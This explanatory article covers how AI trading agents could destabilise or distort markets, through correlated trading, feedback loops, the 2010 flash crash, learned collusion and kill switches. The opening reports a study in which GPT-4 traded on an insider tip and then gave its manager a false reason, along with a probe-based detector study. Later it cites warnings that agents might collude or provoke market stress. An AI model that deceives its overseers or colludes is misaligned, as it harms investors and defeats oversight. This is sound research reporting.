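These errors look like confusion, but a model can also conceal its real reason for a trade. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company. It received messages saying that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and then a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 knew that management disapproved of trading on inside information, but it often bought the shares anyway.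 When it reported to its manager, it usually gave a different reason for the trade.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues later reproduced this behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.3 (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025). They used its answers to test whether a detector could recognise deception from the model's internal activity. Both experiments used an artificial situation designed to encourage this behaviour, and both models are now old, so the results can't show how often current agents would do the same with real money.

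GPT-4's report to its manager looked harmless, and so did the trade, since buying shares in a company is ordinary. Only the earlier message with the tip revealed the problem. A review can therefore detect such trades only if the firm records everything the agent reads and compares it with the agent's orders and explanations.

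## Can many trading agents destabilise a market together?

Many similar trading agents could destabilise a market, and even cause a crash, by buying or selling at the same moment. This is called correlated trading. A few agents could also harm other traders through learned coordination, in which each agent learns that trading less aggressively keeps profits high. This can make prices less accurate for years without any sudden move. The evidence for both comes from theory, simulations and crashes that older kinds of automation made worse.

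### How a little similarity adds up

If a thousand agents trade independently, most of their orders cancel out, because some buy while others sell. What moves the price is the imbalance left over. Suppose each of *n* agents sends an order that averages zero (purchases count as positive, sales as negative) and has variance σ². Suppose also that any two agents' orders have correlation ρ. The variance of the imbalance is the sum of the *n* variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs:

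variance of the imbalance = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the agents were independent, the variance would be nσ², so the factor in square brackets is the effect of similarity. For 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95. The typical imbalance is the square root of the variance, so it is about seven times as large as for independent agents.

If a typical order is $1,000, the imbalances are:

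| Correlation between agents | Typical imbalance | Compared with independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $32,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | $105,000 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | $226,000 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | $448,000 | 14.2 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | 31.6 |

A firm could hardly notice a correlation of 0.05 between agents' orders by watching its own agent, because one agent's orders would explain only 0.25 per cent of the variation in another's. The problem appears only when all the agents' orders are added together.

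Adding more agents doesn't solve it either. With 100,000 independent agents, the typical imbalance falls from about 3 per cent of all the money they trade to 0.3 per cent. With a correlation of 0.05, it stays above 22 per cent however many agents there are. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, says that a market can produce sensible prices even if each trader is naive, but only if their mistakes are independent. Agents that run the same model or learned from similar data may make the same mistakes.

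Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this correlation for AI agents in a major market. The correlation could be high at times, as when 1,544 agents in the Terminal Pro fleet bought the same token within an hour. It may also rise in a crisis, when the same piece of news outweighs everything else each agent reads.

### When falling prices trigger more sales

An imbalance does the most damage if the price change it causes leads to more trades in the same direction. Suppose a wave of sales lowers a price by 1 per cent, and agents sell another $40 million for every 1 per cent that the price falls. Suppose also that it takes $100 million of sales to push the price down by 1 per cent, which is a measure of the market's depth. The $40 million then lowers the price by a further 0.4 per cent, which triggers $16 million of sales, and so on. The falls add up to

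1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 per cent.

In general,

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − g), where g = sales triggered by a 1 per cent fall ÷ sales needed to cause one.

Halving the depth to $50 million raises *g* to 0.8 and the total fall to 5 per cent, three times as much as before. At $40 million, *g* reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives an end point. The price then keeps falling until new buyers arrive or trading stops. Depth can shrink quickly because market makers often withdraw when prices become volatile.

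Diversity among the agents makes the fall smaller. If other agents buy $20 million for every 1 per cent fall, net sales in the thinner market are $20 million per 1 per cent, and the total fall is 1.67 per cent instead of 5.

Borrowing strengthens the loop because a trader who has borrowed and runs short of money has to sell, whatever they think the asset is worth. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes the danger of such fire sales when many firms hold similar leveraged positions. Each firm may manage its own risk sensibly and still make the price fall worse, since it has little reason to consider how its sales affect everyone else.

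### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 20 minutes. Automated programs reacting to one another took part, though none were AI agents of today's kind. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, published the official report that September.

By their account, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, at 2:32 p.m. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect the shares it held against a fall in price. Prices were already dropping that day because of worries about Greek government debt. The company's execution algorithm was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

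High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Volume rose although few new buyers had arrived, and the fund's algorithm responded by selling faster. At 9 per cent of volume, the algorithm would sell 4,500 contracts if 50,000 traded in a minute, and 9,000 if fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 100,000.

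The E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and waiting buy orders shrank to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. By the time trading resumed, selling had eased. Buyers then returned and the price began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after an extreme price move so that staff could check what was happening, and many systems paused at the same time. Some firms then stayed out of the market. With hardly any genuine buy orders left, sell orders reached placeholder prices that market makers had never expected to trade at, and some shares sold for a cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m.

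People still disagree about the causes. The exchange operator CME objected that the fund's order was a genuine hedge, made up less than 9 per cent of trading while it ran, and was more than half unfilled when prices began to recover. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual E-mini trades and found that high-frequency traders had not changed their usual pattern as prices fell. Their usual trading, harmless on an ordinary day, may therefore have made the crash worse.

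In 2015 US authorities blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large deceptive orders in the E-mini market. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) reconstructed the trading and considered it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. Their results fit the official explanation of a badly executed sale in a fragile market.

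The fund's size alone can't explain the crash, since it sold most of its contracts during the recovery. Its algorithm was dangerous because it reacted to volume that other programs were creating. Individual shares were damaged when many firms' systems followed the same sensible instruction to stop trading.

### How traders can gain by holding back

Two traders are enough for learned coordination. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which both traders know what an asset is really worth. They can profit from this knowledge, but their purchases push up the price they pay. Noise traders add random orders. Other investors, whom the paper calls information-insensitive, respond to the price but not to news about the asset. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price.

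Suppose an asset with a starting price of $100 is really worth $112, every 1,000 shares that the two traders buy add $1 to the price, and all the shares trade at the final price:

| Shares bought | Final price | Trader A's profit | Trader B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 each | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 each | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| A buys 4,000, B buys 3,000 | $107 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

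Buying 4,000 each is the competitive outcome, because neither trader could earn more by changing only their own order. A cartel would buy 3,000 each. The cartel is unstable, since A can gain $2,000 by buying more while B still buys 3,000. The cartel also makes the price less accurate, because it reaches $106 instead of $108.

Dou and colleagues score profits on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (a perfect cartel):

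score = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit).

In the example, a profit of $17,500 each would score 0.75.

The simulated traders start without a strategy. They use Q-learning, a method of trial and error that keeps a table of how valuable each order size seems to be in each situation. After a trade, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

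Because the formula includes the next situation, a trader can learn that an order is profitable now but makes the next period worse. Each trader receives the current asset's value and the previous period's value and price. It has no access to the other trader's orders and can't send messages. At first it often tries orders at random, but over time it more often chooses the one with the highest estimate.

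Dou and colleagues ran each version of the market 1,000 times, continuing each run until no trader's strategy had changed for a million periods. When there was little random trading and many investors were insensitive to information, the average score was about 0.75 and profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level.

### Punishment and learned caution

In that market, the traders had learned to punish large orders. When the researchers forced one trader to place a larger order for a single period, it gained and the other lost. In the next period both traded aggressively, the price moved sharply, and both lost money. After that, they held back again. When the researchers stopped showing the traders the previous price, the score dropped to zero, so the high profits depended on using the price to detect large orders.

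When there is heavy random trading, the traders can't infer enough about each other from the price for punishment to work. Their profits still stayed above the competitive level, because they had learned to be too cautious. Suppose a large order is equally likely to earn $30,000 or lose $10,000, while a small one always earns $8,000. The large order is better because it earns $10,000 on average. A trader that wins on its first large order will keep placing them and learn their true average, but one that loses may switch to small orders and rarely try a large one again, so it never corrects its mistake. If both traders make this mistake, both earn more than they would by competing.

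In this version, when the researchers forced one trader to place a larger order, the other didn't react. The same happened wherever information-insensitive investors were scarce, even with little random trading. Dou and colleagues call the learned punishment "artificial intelligence" and the learned caution "artificial stupidity".

Both make the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. In one simulation with little random trading, each of the two informed traders earned about 54 units, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. With more random trading, the informed traders still earned about 54 each, but the investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Adding more informed traders weakened the effect. In correlated trading, by contrast, adding similar agents increases the imbalance.

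### Do other simulations agree?

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated part of the experiment in a simpler market and found that the traders again learned to trade cautiously. Their Q-learning traders closed 86 per cent of the gap between competition and a cartel. The researchers copied the running market, forced one trader in the copy to place a larger order, and compared the two versions. The rival did not react, and the larger order paid off. Traders that took only the current period into account, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even more cautiously.

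Their simpler market leaves out the information-insensitive investors. Dou and colleagues don't expect traders to learn to punish without those investors, so the experiment doesn't refute the learned punishment. Tran and Yu did find a clear punishment scheme among Q-learning programs that set prices for goods, where a rival's price is easy to see.

Language models that Tran and Yu asked only to maximise profit behaved differently, earning no more than competitive traders would. In 24 tests where the traders could see each other's orders, no trader punished a rival for trading more. When the researchers let traders run by one of the models exchange messages, about 80 per cent of the messages proposed acting together, so a regulator who read only the messages would wrongly suspect a cartel. The traders made no threats and did not respond when one of them broke ranks.

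Profits can also wrongly suggest collusion. A small language model that learned by trading against copies of itself came to set its order size to the asset value given in its prompt. In one market, this happened to earn 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would earn. The model ordered the same amount when it traded alone.

The exception was in a pricing game, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched a rival's price cuts in full, but only two of its eight sessions reached prices like a cartel's. The trading tests covered a few models, mostly small ones, and Tran and Yu warn that the results don't prove language models can't collude.

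Researchers have also found profits above the competitive level in other trading tasks. When Cont and Xiong had learning programs act as rival market makers, the gap between the programs' buying and selling prices settled above the competitive level, according to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024). *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) reports a similar effect among programs that split up large orders.

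### From the simulation to real markets

The simulated traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, even 20 million periods would take more than three years of normal US trading days. The simulated market's rules never changed, but a real market would change many times over those years.

Dou and colleagues point out that firms can train their programs much faster in simulated markets. But a program that learned to trade against simulated rivals may meet quite different ones in real markets. Coordination is more plausible if a few firms buy similar programs from the same supplier and leave them running against one another.

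Learned caution should also be fragile when firms check their software. In Tran and Yu's market, a trader who abandoned it gained 23 per cent of a period's competitive profit, so each firm had a reason to correct its own program. The correction is simple in a simulation, where the program has to learn from estimates of what its unplaced orders would have earned as well as from the orders it placed. Learned punishment is harder to undo because a firm that trades more aggressively loses money as soon as its rivals respond.

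Critics also object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers rule out any agreement or intent. He has a point in everyday language, especially about learned caution, where neither trader responds to the other. But other investors get worse prices either way. The distinction matters more for the remedy, since a regulator might prohibit a punishment strategy but could only ask a firm to fix a learning error.

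Competition law offers little help with either. Dou and colleagues note that it relies on evidence of communication or shared intent, and their traders show neither. They were still revising the paper for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025, so it had not completed peer review. The paper makes a good case that such coordination is possible, but it can't show how common it is.

### The Bank of England's warnings

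In an April 2025 analysis, the Bank of England warned that firms might take increasingly similar positions if they relied on a few widely available models or data sets, or if they independently arrived at the same designs. They could then all sell together in a crisis. It also warned that models with more autonomy might learn to collude without their managers noticing, or learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

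These were warnings about what could happen. The Bank found that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. Firms were experimenting with them, but good data was scarce in many markets, and a model could behave unpredictably in conditions it had not been trained on.

In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank told the committee that it was running simulations and working with other countries to study how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding.

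Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a more urgent warning in June. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". Agents could amplify price swings in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same trigger, especially if they have drifted from their original objectives. She therefore thinks regulators need to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

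The research she described includes *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are running with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. BIS plans to compare them with agents that follow simple rules, find out what makes their trades alike, and test whether they amplify a shock. An experimenter could, for example, give all the agents the same model and then different ones, and measure how much ρ changes. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June, so it can't yet support any rule.

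### Would a market-wide kill switch help?

Breeden also raised the possibility of safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She said simulations could explore whether such safeguards are needed and whether agents' objectives could include public goals such as stability.

A firm's kill switch stops one trader, but a market-wide switch for AI agents might stop many buyers and market makers along with the sellers. The formula for the total fall shows when a market-wide switch would backfire. Suppose a 1 per cent fall triggers $70 million of sales, $40 million of them by agents, and the market's depth is $100 million. Then *g* is 0.7, and a first fall of 1 per cent grows to 3.3 per cent.

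If the agents also provide 60 per cent of the depth, stopping them leaves $30 million of sales and $40 million of depth. That raises *g* to 0.75 and the total fall to 4 per cent, so the switch makes the crash worse even though it removes more than half of the selling. If the agents provide only 30 per cent of the depth, *g* drops to 0.43 and the total fall is about 1.8 per cent.

In this simple model, stopping the agents helps only if their share of the selling is larger than their share of the depth. A regulator would have to work out both shares during a crisis, from orders that may not show whether an AI agent sent them. The shares could also change within seconds, as they did in the flash crash when firms' programs stopped trading.

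As with a firm's own kill switch, stopping the agents doesn't undo the trades they have already made. Thousands of owners left with half-finished trades may all try to sell, either by hand or through their agents as soon as they can trade again.

Pausing trading for everyone avoids some of these problems, because it stops both buyers and sellers and gives new buyers time to arrive. The five-second pause in 2010 worked this way, although it covered only one contract, and trading elsewhere remained chaotic for several more minutes. A pause that covered only some markets could push sellers into those still open. Traders who expect a pause may also rush to sell before it begins. A more selective switch could block orders that increase an agent's risk but let it keep offering prices and reduce its positions. This would preserve more of the market's depth, but an exchange would need to know each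 agent's holdings to apply it.

### Why AI agents might make markets steadier

Agents would stabilise prices if they bought assets that had fallen too far. In the earlier example, $20 million of such purchases for every 1 per cent fall cut the total fall from 5 to 1.67 per cent. An agent can compare a company's share price with its accounts in seconds, and it doesn't panic as people can.

There is some evidence that they can. When language models took the place of people in classic laboratory experiments on herding, they relied mainly on their own information and made more rational decisions than people had. But instructions to maximise profit, which most owners would want an agent to do, could lead the models to follow the crowd. The DXAP agents described earlier also favoured the day's biggest price movers far more than chance would explain, a pattern that has little to do with fundamentals.

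Firms may also differ enough for their trades to offset one another. The Bank of England found that high-frequency firms and hedge funds using systematic strategies tended to develop their models in-house, and that no single technique had proved best. It also said that better use of data could help leveraged firms avoid being caught off guard by price moves, and that personalised investment products might make trades less alike. The case for diversity is weaker among retail investors, because many of their agents run on models from the same few AI companies.

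Better forecasts can also encourage market makers to keep trading when prices are volatile, which adds depth to the market. But the Bank's analysis cites a 2024 speech by Jonathan Hall, then a member of its Financial Policy Committee, for the possibility that a market could become more efficient on ordinary days and less resilient in a crisis. A year of calm trading would therefore be poor evidence that AI agents make markets safer.

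### Has it happened yet?

As of November 2026, no regulator or exchange appears to have attributed a market-wide disruption to AI agents. Breeden's speech in June mentions no such event. The Terminal Pro buying rush involved only one small token, and ordinary speculation may explain part of it.

Such an event could be hard to recognise. Exchange records show which firm sent an order, but not normally which model generated it or what inputs the model had. Investigators would need the agents' prompts and logs from many firms and private investors, and some private investors' software keeps neither. The official report on the 2010 flash crash took nearly five months, even though the trading programs were much simpler then, and researchers were still arguing about its conclusions seven years later.
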